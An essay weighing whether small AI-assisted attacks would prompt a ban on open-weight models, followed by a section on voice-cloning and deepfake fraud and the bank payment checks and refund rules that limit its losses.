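Scott Alexander expects small disasters to bring about a ban on open models, so he doesn't think people should campaign for one yet. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster and tends to overreact once one has begun. He also expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. So the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one, and he thinks that would be enough to make the government panic. He argues that anyone who demands a ban before then will probably lose, and will have less influence left for dangers that give no warning.

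He concedes that AI may improve too quickly for a small attack to come first, but he answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would be enough to alarm governments.

The chance of a warning before AI makes attackers far more effective depends partly on how often they try. Suppose a year passes between AI doubling an attacker's effectiveness and AI multiplying it by a thousand. If somebody attempts an attack every two years on average, there is a 61% chance that nobody tries during that year. If AI raises the rate to three attempts a year, the chance falls to 5%. But an attempt works as a warning only if people notice it and connect it with AI. If they do so for one attempt in five, the chance of getting no warning is 55% even with three attempts a year.

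Alexander's own evidence counts against him here, because an attack that kills nobody is much less likely to cause a panic. The police might still find a suspect's conversations with a model, and a foiled plot could frighten people too. But if the suspect used a private copy of an open model, no provider could notice those conversations or hand them over.

Hacking hasn't yet had the effect he expects. The attacks of October 2026 took government websites offline and left victims without help, but by early December the United States had not banned open models. The attacks aren't a fair test of his prediction, though, because hardly anyone has traced them to an open model.

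A ban imposed after a small attack could not recall the weights people had already copied, but it might still do a lot of good. If the best open model at the time could only double an attacker's effectiveness, a ban would keep attackers from getting the next one. The danger is that people would keep improving the model they had, as Z.ai did when it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores for exploiting software without changing the base model. If a jump of that size happened in biology, the first open model to enable a small attack might also already be able to help with a large one.

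A government that plans to wait for a small attack as a warning before restricting open models has even more reason to buy masks and pay for screening now. These defences take time to put in place, and if the warning comes, it will be too late to start on them.

### Cloned voices and payment checks

Fraud is so common that people constantly get chances to learn from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats AI's use in scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented. Fraudsters exploit people's trust in a familiar voice, which, like people's vulnerability to viruses, can't be patched. But banks and companies can change what happens after someone has been fooled.

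Voice cloning is already good enough for phone scams. In listening tests that Sarah Barrington and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025, people judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who keeps a copy of a free voice model from that year doesn't need a better one to deceive a worried parent on a bad phone line.

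A video call no longer proves who is on it. In January 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined one with convincing fakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues, and then made 15 transfers totalling about $25 million. The fraud might have failed, however good the fakes were, if a second person had been required to call the finance chief on a known number before approving any large payment.

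Banks can build checks like that into the payment itself. Since 2020, large British banks have compared the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account and warned the customer if the names differ. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives the fraudster's bank as well as the victim's a reason to stop suspicious payments.

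According to the industry body UK Finance, British losses to this kind of fraud fell from £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024, while voice cloning was becoming cheap and convincing. The refund rule came too late to explain much of the fall. Most of these frauds involve no cloned voice, so the figures don't measure how well the checks work against voice cloning. But they do show that better tools for deception don't necessarily lead to higher losses.

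Criminals also adapted. Fraud using stolen card details in online and phone purchases rose by 11% in 2024, to about £400 million. UK Finance attributed part of the increase to fraudsters who talk people into revealing their banks' one-time codes, which had been a defence against an earlier kind of fraud.

The protection is also uneven. The British refund rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments in cryptocurrency or most businesses, so it would not have helped Arup. American banks generally don't have to refund a customer who was deceived into making a transfer. People over 60 reported losing nearly $5 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI, although most of that didn't involve cloned voices.

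A family can agree on a code word, or hang up and call the relative back on their usual number, and either would defeat most calls that fake a relative in trouble. Either takes five minutes and costs nothing. Many families will take these precautions only after a call has fooled one of them, and a frightened grandfather may forget the code word or be too embarrassed to ask for it.
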